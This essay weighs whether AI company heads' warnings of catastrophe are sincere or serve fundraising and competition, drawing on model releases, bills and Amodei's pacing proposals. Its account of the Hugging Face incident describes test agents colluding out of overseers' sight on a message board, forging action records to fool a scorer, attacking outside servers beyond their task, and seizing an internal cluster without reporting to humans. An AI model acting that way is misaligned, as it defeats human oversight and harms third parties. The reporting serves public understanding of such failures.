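| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Three company heads ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war | A leaked Google memo said so, but GPT-4 was far ahead | Anthropic was; Google DeepMind had no need to | GPT-4 |
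| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Mostly warnings about China | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic were | A cheap, strong open-weight model |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Altman said investors were overexcited | Possibly, since GPT-5 was a small step | OpenAI and Anthropic were | A disappointing release |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Amodei warned of several kinds of catastrophe | No clear change | Yes | Better coding agents |
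| Company papers, around June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic called for a global slowdown | No clear change | Yes, both were preparing to go public | Claude Mythos Preview and other new models |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nearly 1,400 people asked the US government to plan for a slowdown | Yes, Kimi K3 had just appeared | Many of their employers were | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
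| Calls for pacing, September 2026 | Amodei asked for slower progress, and his main rivals agreed | It had shrunk in July, but Anthropic had since released a better model | Anthropic was; OpenAI postponed its listing | Two reports on the Hugging Face attack |

At least one of the companies involved was raising money, or about to, at the time of every warning. Fundraising therefore can't explain why warnings came at some times and not at others. It may still have been necessary for every warning, but we can't test that if a company is always raising money.

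### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue almost any passage of text in passable prose. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI then released three larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model in November. By then, two computer science graduates had built their own copy, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

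Critics cite GPT-2 because OpenAI's warning about it looks like the start of a habit of advertising models by calling them dangerous, although nobody at OpenAI had suggested that it could end the world. The timing fits a financial explanation, since OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the month after the announcement and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. A shrinking lead is a poor explanation because a copy of the model appeared six months after the warning. OpenAI also had no product to sell until 2020, so any sales pitch was aimed at investors.

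### The "no moat" memo

On 4 May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a lasting advantage that stops rivals from taking a company's customers. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and the engineer argued that hobbyists were improving on it within weeks, for a tiny fraction of what Google spent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement 26 days later.

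This is the best early example for the view that a shrinking lead causes warnings, but it has several problems. The memo was one engineer's opinion, and it recommended that Google publish more of its own work and learn from the hobbyists, which is the opposite of restricting open models. It was also premature, because open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. In a February 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, Altman had already called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

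A shortage of money doesn't explain the signatures very well either. Anthropic had announced a $450 million investment a week earlier, and OpenAI had received a multibillion-dollar commitment from Microsoft in January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also signed, and his company could rely on Alphabet's profits.

### Two tests in 2025

DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was a much more serious threat to the leading companies than the hobbyists working with LLaMA. It nearly matched OpenAI's best public model at reasoning, anyone could download it, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. If a threatened lead makes company heads talk about extinction, we would expect them to have done so then.

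Altman called R1 impressive and promised better models. In an essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued for stricter controls on chip sales to China, mainly because of what powerful AI could do for China's military. In March OpenAI described DeepSeek to the US government as state-controlled and suggested restrictions on Chinese models. So the companies did ask for protection when their lead was threatened, but they justified the requests by pointing to China.

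Amodei did complain in February that an international AI summit in Paris had paid too little attention to the technology's risks, but he had been warning about those risks for years. The new Trump administration had little patience with talk of AI safety, so a cynical executive might have avoided the subject because raising it wouldn't have worked. R1 therefore counts against a simple rule that a shrinking lead produces doomerism, and less strongly against the idea that companies use whichever argument suits the government of the day.

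If AI companies use warnings as a flattering excuse for disappointing models, OpenAI could have done so after GPT-5's poor reception by saying that it was deliberately holding back a more dangerous model. Altman instead told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. OpenAI had also just released two open-weight models, an odd choice if it hoped to frighten governments into restricting such models.

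Altman made his most dramatic remarks before GPT-5 launched. On a podcast in July he compared the people building AI to the Manhattan Project scientists, who looked at what they had made and wondered what they had done. The sales-pitch version predicts this timing, as the remarks made an unreleased product sound momentous and it then disappointed people. In September Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, but he had already given a range of 10% to 25% in 2023, so GPT-5 had not obviously changed his stated estimate.

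### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a small team from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research have each described what happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note on a shared server asking whether other agents had found a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart and off the internet. The server was only supposed to supply them with software, but they learned to leave each other messages on it and to reach the internet through it. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the server, and the security staff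 rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The people in charge of the repair didn't know that the agents had been talking to each other.

OpenAI then restarted a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

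On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board and asked for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board over the next five days. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

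The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated, so they tried to fool the scorer. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some persuaded agents with little computing budget left to ruin their own chances in experiments that might help the rest. Others learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. METR found such forgeries in about 7% of the records it examined, though the forgeries it found were all small and obvious tests.

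The agents targeted Hugging Face in search of information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. By the next afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack. They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and more passwords before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

Many of the agents recognised they were doing something wrong. One paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems without permission, then carried on when another agent wrote "GO" on the board. A few refused to take part. None told a human, although METR's search found between three and six that briefly considered it, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

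All of this was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

OpenAI took a week to find out that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

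### What people dispute about the attack

METR found that the models already had the test answers and were mostly trying to find out how to hide their cheating. OpenAI's first explanation in July, that they were trying "to obtain test solutions" from Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026), was wrong. This makes the incident more alarming, because trying to hide cheating is more worrying than trying to steal answers.

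Critics have also argued that the main problem was OpenAI's carelessness. Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* points out that ExploitGym asks models to break into computers, and concludes that nothing had gone rogue and no surprising new ability had appeared. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes security researchers who thought the attack was conspicuous, relied on old techniques and should have been stopped. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could cause a breakaway hacking incident.

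OpenAI largely admits the carelessness. It had switched off the safeguards that its public models have, and it was not running its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning during these tests. It later found that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But the company's carelessness doesn't make the agents' behaviour harmless. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program, and many noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Newport's point about what ExploitGym asks for explains the hacking, but not the message board, the forged records or the recruitment of volunteers.

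Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, accepts that the attack happened and that OpenAI did not stage it. She objects that OpenAI presented its own negligence as proof of its models' capabilities shortly before a planned share offering, writing that "The apology doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI's July statement does dwell on the models' abilities, and the company enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives security teams access to them. Its August account is much harder to read as an advertisement, since it describes missed warnings, a server rebuilt before anyone understood what had been on it, and agents that wasted enormous effort because of a misunderstanding. Altman also postponed the offering six weeks after Klonick's article.

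The independence of METR's investigation is open to question. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed a list of seven questions, which left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that no other industry would call this independent.

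OpenAI's control over the report makes it more likely to understate the company's failings. METR also worried about errors introduced by GPT-5.6 Sol. Three people had six days to study about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they relied on the model to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on that same model. METR thinks the model may have described the agents too charitably, but also that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. The broad outline is still reliable, because Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers before anyone knew who was responsible.

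The largest disagreement is about what the attack means for the future. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a handful of agents that had escaped separately. She ended up thinking that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over, beginning with the company that built the AI. This is her own judgement, not a finding of the report. It depends on agents being able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company, which she thought they could probably do within six months.

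### September 2026

By September, Amodei had every suggested motive for his warnings: a strong open-weight rival, an upcoming share offering, evidence of faster progress and a frightening incident. Kimi K3 and the attack became public on the same day, 16 July. The order of events still rules out some explanations.

K3 and the attack can't explain Amodei's January essay or the papers in which OpenAI and Anthropic called for a global slowdown, which came out about six weeks before them. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) noted that Amodei had been giving most of the essay's warnings for years, though he now put some of them in starker terms. Kahn also called the essay in many ways a "marketing message", because Anthropic's safety work makes its models more reliable and businesses like that, but he did not think this made Amodei insincere.

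Amodei and Anthropic changed what they were asking for during 2026. In January Amodei thought that substantially slowing the technology was unrealistic. By June his company was calling for a slowdown, and in September he made the case himself and proposed a plan. K3 and the attack could have caused only the last part of that shift. The timing of the June call fits better with the faster progress that Amodei dates to roughly that summer, and with Anthropic's preparations for going public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, at a valuation of $965 billion, and Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June.

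Anthropic was not short of money, having just raised $65 billion and made an operating profit that quarter. The relief version therefore does not explain well what Anthropic said in June or in September. It is a better explanation for OpenAI, which was losing more than it earned. The sales-pitch version could still apply to Anthropic, because it requires only an upcoming sale of shares, which Anthropic had.

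K3 alarmed people in the industry. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and that K3 then beat the best American models at one kind of coding. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, open models had not been so close to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that the heads of American AI companies would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they were "clearly worried" about the competition.

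But worry about K3 didn't sound much like worry about extinction. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". As with R1, the threat to the lead prompted an argument suited to that threat, in this case a complaint about who would own AI and profit from it.

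The timing of Amodei's essay also suggests that he was responding to the attack. He published it 58 days after K3 appeared and 17 days after METR's report, which he linked to. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 eleven days before the essay, so its lead looked stronger than it had in July. If he had mainly feared K3, he would have had more reason to call for a slowdown in late July, though a long essay takes time to write and K3 was still a competitor when he published.

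Some of the essay's ideas had also appeared in public during those 17 days. Cotra's forecast of six months came out on 28 August, two weeks before Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months. Platformer quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writing on 31 August that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". In his essay, Amodei uses almost the same words to ask every leading company to do this. This suggests that researchers who study such failures influenced the essay. A cynic could reply that a company preparing a campaign would also agree on its wording beforehand.

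OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain as an attempt to protect a lead. After the attack it stopped a form of training on its newest models, and on 26 August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, while none of its rivals had agreed to stop. If OpenAI had wanted only to stay ahead, it would have kept training. It might have welcomed the delay if it wanted to save money, although it says the security work was itself costly. It would also have stopped training if it was frightened or feared being blamed for a second attack.

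### What a proper count would need

Eight episodes chosen with hindsight are not enough to identify a cause, and a different selection would give a different impression. Adding Altman's 2015 blog post, written when he had no AI company to finance, would weaken the case that warnings follow a shortage of money, while listing Mythos Preview separately would strengthen it.

People also tend to look for a cause until they find one that fits. Suppose there were six warnings, and some irrelevant condition holds half the time. The chance that it held before all six is 1 in 64. But if a critic considers ten such conditions, the chance that at least one of them fits perfectly is

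1 − (63/64)^10 = 15%.

Incidents have a similar problem, because there are so many of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents defying their users or developers. If 24 incidents fell at random over a year, the chance that a warning on any given day had followed at least one of them within the previous two weeks would be

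1 − (351/365)^24 = 61%.

So a warning's timing just after an incident is weak evidence that the incident prompted it, unless the incident was exceptional. The Hugging Face attack was exceptional, but it is only one case.

A better study would start from a fixed list of people, such as the heads of the five largest AI companies, and collect everything they said in public over several years. This would include months in which nobody warned of anything, because researchers need them for comparison. Readers who didn't know the dates or the speakers would mark which statements predicted a catastrophe and which asked for a slowdown. Researchers would separately record the lag as people estimated it at the time, each company's cash and fundraising, and dangerous incidents. They would then check whether warnings became more frequent after each kind of event.

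METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically, which would help show whether warnings follow incidents if the logs included when executives heard about each one. The public learned on 21 July that OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but some OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehaving in May. A warning in June could therefore seem to come before the danger even if the speaker already knew about it.

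Researchers would also have to count related statements, such as the July letter, Amodei's essay and its endorsements, as one event. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret for the summer of 2026, when nearly all the relevant events happened at once.

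## Who would gain from what the companies ask for?

A company protecting its lead should want rules that hold back trailing competitors, one trying to impress investors should want vague rules, and one short of money should want public support or joint limits on spending. By the end of 2026, Amodei and Anthropic had made proposals detailed enough to compare with these predictions.

### Amodei's plan and principles

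Amodei's September plan had three steps. AI companies would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in more detail:

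1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
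5. The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The table estimates who would pay for each measure, judging by the wording of the proposals.

| Measure | Anthropic | Closed rivals | Small companies | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Low, as it already does many | Low to moderate | None below the frontier | About the same as for closed developers |
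| Tests, with power to block | High if a model fails | High if a model fails | None below the frontier | Higher, as users can remove safeguards |
| Embedded evaluators | Low, as it already has some | Low for OpenAI, higher for others | None below the frontier | Moderate for the largest |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | High while it leads | High for the closest | None | Low while they trail |
| Industry-wide speed limit | High | High | Low, unless it covers them | Low, unless it covers them |
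| Chip controls and action against distillation | Low | Low | Low for most | High in China |

The wait is hard to explain as a way to protect a lead. It would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer several months behind could use its own best model for research immediately. A speed limit would also let followers catch up unless it slowed them too.

The power to block a model could be very expensive for Anthropic. Suppose a blocked model would have brought in half of its annualised revenue of $68 billion, and the block lasts 90 days. If customers did not settle for an older model, Anthropic would lose

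0.5 × $68 billion × 90/365 = $8.4 billion.

A cynical company would ask for such a power only if it expected the government never to use it, or to use it mainly on others.

Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. But Amodei's publicly stated "Race to the Top" theory, in which a company adopts a safer practice and then gets others to copy it, would also lead him to ask for the rule. For example, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. Karpf's observation is therefore consistent with Anthropic trying either to burden its rivals or to make them safer.

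The effect on small companies depends largely on which companies the law covers. If compliance cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue on it, while a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 20%. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as others were trying to catch up. That could happen if a limit on the pace of development applied to every company, because smaller developers would then be unable to close the gap.

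### How the main bills treat open-weight models

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties:

- **Any developer** that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report on it and notify the government of serious safety incidents.
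- **Large developers** also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. They have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years.
- **Very large developers** must also hire a licensed organisation to assess them continually. For them, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Rep. Obernolte's office quotes Rep. Scott Franklin as saying the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spares startups. The bill's thresholds support his claim, and the government could raise them but not lower them.

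The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not exempt open-weight models. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer who releases the weights of an existing frontier model may have to reassess its risks and publish a new report. That burden is modest, and adding a major new feature to a closed model could trigger the same duty.

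Emergency orders could be more serious. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, along with modified versions and later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who had independently downloaded the weights could apparently keep using them.

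The lowest threshold also lets some followers escape, because it depends on computing power instead of ability. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of tokens it trains on, then multiplies by six. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

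less than a fifth of the threshold. Many large open-weight models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so an efficient one could come close to the frontier without falling under the law.

Amodei had also proposed a computing-power threshold that June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A threshold based on what a model can do would have served him better if he had mainly wanted to restrict efficient followers.

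If a relative stall explains AI doomerism, the companies should want rules that bind open-weight models, so an exemption for those models would have counted against that explanation. The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption, but it puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies, which include most of the leaders. The Act is also weak evidence of what the companies want, since they did not introduce it.

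Other laws could be harder on open-weight developers. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so without an exception the act would effectively ban releasing the weights of such systems. California's legislature addressed this problem in 2024 by limiting a similar requirement to copies the developer controls, but the governor vetoed the bill. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless it classes them as posing a systemic risk.

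Companies that benefit from open-weight models lobby too. Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July. The next month, Microsoft (2026) published an open letter arguing that relying on closed models "weakens competition" and that safety may depend on letting more people test the models. Microsoft wants to offer its customers a choice of models and Nvidia wants to sell more chips, so they are acting out of self-interest as much as Anthropic is.

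### Chips and copying

Chinese developers make the open-weight models closest to the frontier, and Congress could not easily enforce a safety law against them. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with measures against China. According to Stanton, Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect American companies' weights and secrets, and crack down on distillation.

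These measures fit the stalled-frontier explanation better than anything else he asks for. They would hurt the trailing competitors that most threaten Anthropic. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies, so it would lose very little, and far less than Nvidia.

Whether the controls would protect a lead during a slowdown depends on how much they slowed Chinese developers. Suppose the closed models are 40 points ahead on some test, and their makers slow from gaining 10 points a month to gaining 5. The lead would grow by a point a month if the controls slowed Chinese developers from 10 points a month to 4, but it would be gone in 20 months if the controls slowed them only to 7.

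But someone who sincerely wanted to slow down would need the same measures. Amodei believes it would be dangerous for an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first, and a slowdown that applied only to American companies would make that more likely. He also argued for chip controls in January 2025, when he was not asking for a slowdown.

The government was also open to such measures without any talk of extinction. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reports that in July an official left open the possibility of action on open-source models because of concerns about China.

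### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is useful evidence of motive because Anthropic did not write it to impress the public.

Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could immediately suspend a model for up to 45 days, and courts could review the suspension only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft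 did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The FRONTIER Act would license the outside organisations that assess the largest companies, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model.

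Both bills would override some state laws on AI safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that any such override should be "surgical", but the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make dangerous models harder to stop.

The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its rules on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. The last was one of the two concerns behind Amodei's call for pacing, so its inclusion is some evidence that the concern is genuine.

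A company trying to hold back its followers is unlikely to have written this draft, which would have spared all the leading developers, including Anthropic's closest rivals, from strict rules. Hashim also mentions nothing in it aimed at open-weight models. The draft fits the sales-pitch explanation better, because a company can warn of catastrophe and still prefer rules that seldom interfere with sales.

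Anthropic may also have feared the US government, with which it had been in conflict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that it couldn't enforce them against everyone. Fear of a hostile administration doesn't rule out a sincere fear of AI.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. He also said the threshold for blocking a model, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, came from California law. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures.

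Cimino defended the courts' role as a protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new for Anthropic to have worked out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied, and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

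Amodei's November principles were much stricter than the draft, with licensed evaluators and limits on the pace of progress. By then the draft had embarrassed his company. In December he said that he had not read it and that his staff had gone beyond what they were supposed to do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft is better evidence about Anthropic's lobbyists than about him, but it still matters because they talk to Congress.

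### Would pacing save the companies money?

None of the five principles limits what a company may spend on training runs or data centres. The waiting period would not save much money either, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Only the industry-wide speed limit looks likely to reduce spending, but Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training.

In a slowdown, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computing power it has already promised to buy, but it could shift some of it from research to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, customers paid about $6.80 for every dollar Anthropic spent on the computing needed to serve them. If it shifted $1 billion of computing this way, and the extra customers paid only half as much per dollar, it would take in another $3.4 billion without changing its total spending. A slowdown could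 therefore help Anthropic's finances by raising its income rather than cutting its costs.

A joint slowdown would also need protection from competition law. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Representative Latta of Ohio, would let companies coordinate delays only to reduce AI security risks. Companies that wanted a slowdown to save money would benefit greatly from this exemption, but they would have to hide their reason because it would not qualify.

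AI companies have asked for public money, but not on the grounds that AI could cause a catastrophe. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The following month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of OpenAI's borrowing. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said that the company did not want such guarantees. These requests suggest that OpenAI would have welcomed help with its costs, but they came almost a year before the September warnings.

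Neither Amodei's three steps nor his five principles include public money for AI companies or a public stake in them. In his June essay, he instead suggested that if AI permanently destroyed many jobs, the government could pay people a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. He also thought AI companies should cover increases in electricity prices caused by their data centres. A company hoping for a bailout would probably not volunteer to pay more tax, although supporting a tax is easy when it may never be imposed.

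### Slowing down alone

In September, David Sacks dared the AI companies to slow down without waiting for government, and said that a refusal would expose their warnings as a bid for regulatory capture. By December they had partly done what he asked. OpenAI had halted one form of training after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

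Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at how little Anthropic would slow down. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 would have been more accurate. He calculated that if humanity were six generations of Claude away from losing control, waiting 14 days per generation would give it 84 more days.

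Even that estimate is too high, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes no progress during the wait. Suppose a new model would make Anthropic's researchers 20% faster. Work that takes them 14 days with the old model would take 14 / 1.2 = 11.7 days with the new one, so they would lose only 2.3 days per generation, or 14 days over six generations. If each new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days each time, or 42 in all. The wait therefore slows Anthropic very little until AI speeds up research a great deal, which is when Amodei thinks it would matter most.

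Such a small sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity. Postponing a model for weeks is probably a larger one, but outsiders cannot easily check when Anthropic would otherwise have started training.

Embedded evaluators might provide an independent check on AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments by four organisations a month later, so Anthropic did not bear the burden alone. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Arthur Andersen had a legal role as Enron's auditor and still failed, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would not by itself make them independent.

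Häggström wants much more than evaluators. He believes anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do, and that Amodei should stop. Amodei gives his usual reply about authoritarian states and lost benefits, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

He answers the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that voluntary restraint can't be enough. According to Stanton, he thinks one reckless company could endanger everybody even if the others were careful, so the law has to bind them all. That is a good reason for a company to ask for a law even while it slows down on its own. His argument would have been more convincing if the bill his company took to Congress had been stronger than the one already there.

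## Do people without a financial stake give the same warnings?

Several people warned about AI before the AI companies existed, and others have since done so from outside those companies. A shrinking lead or a shortage of money cannot explain warnings from people with no AI company to protect. Many of them had other interests at stake, though, as do the people who deny the danger.

### Before the companies

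In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, would design a machine better than itself. That machine would do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the first machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

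Good was hopeful when he wrote the article, which began by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Amodei gives much the same reason for not stopping AI development unilaterally. Good was an academic, and no company was trying to build the machine he described.

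Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a nonprofit in 2000 to build superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided it would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right aims. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, began making similar arguments in print in 2003 and published a bestselling book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Yudkowsky lived on donations, and Bostrom on a university salary and grants. Both could expect more money if more people worried about AI, but neither depended on an AI company's share price.

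Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. In their report, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median expert gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2040. The experts also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

The early warnings helped to create the companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This makes it hard to argue that the companies invented the belief behind those warnings.

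However, some of the people who fund independent warnings also own parts of the AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, donated to Yudkowsky's nonprofit, invested in DeepMind, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He was funding the warnings about a decade before Anthropic existed, so his stake in the company can't be why he started.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known scientists to have become alarmed about AI late in their careers. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind today's models.

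Hinton had earned a lot from AI before he left Google. The company bought his small firm for $44 million in 2013 and employed him for the next ten years. He resigned in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. That month, TIME reported, he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

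Hinton was also an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere's chief executive has played down the risk of extinction, which makes it harder to read Hinton's warnings as a sales pitch for the company.

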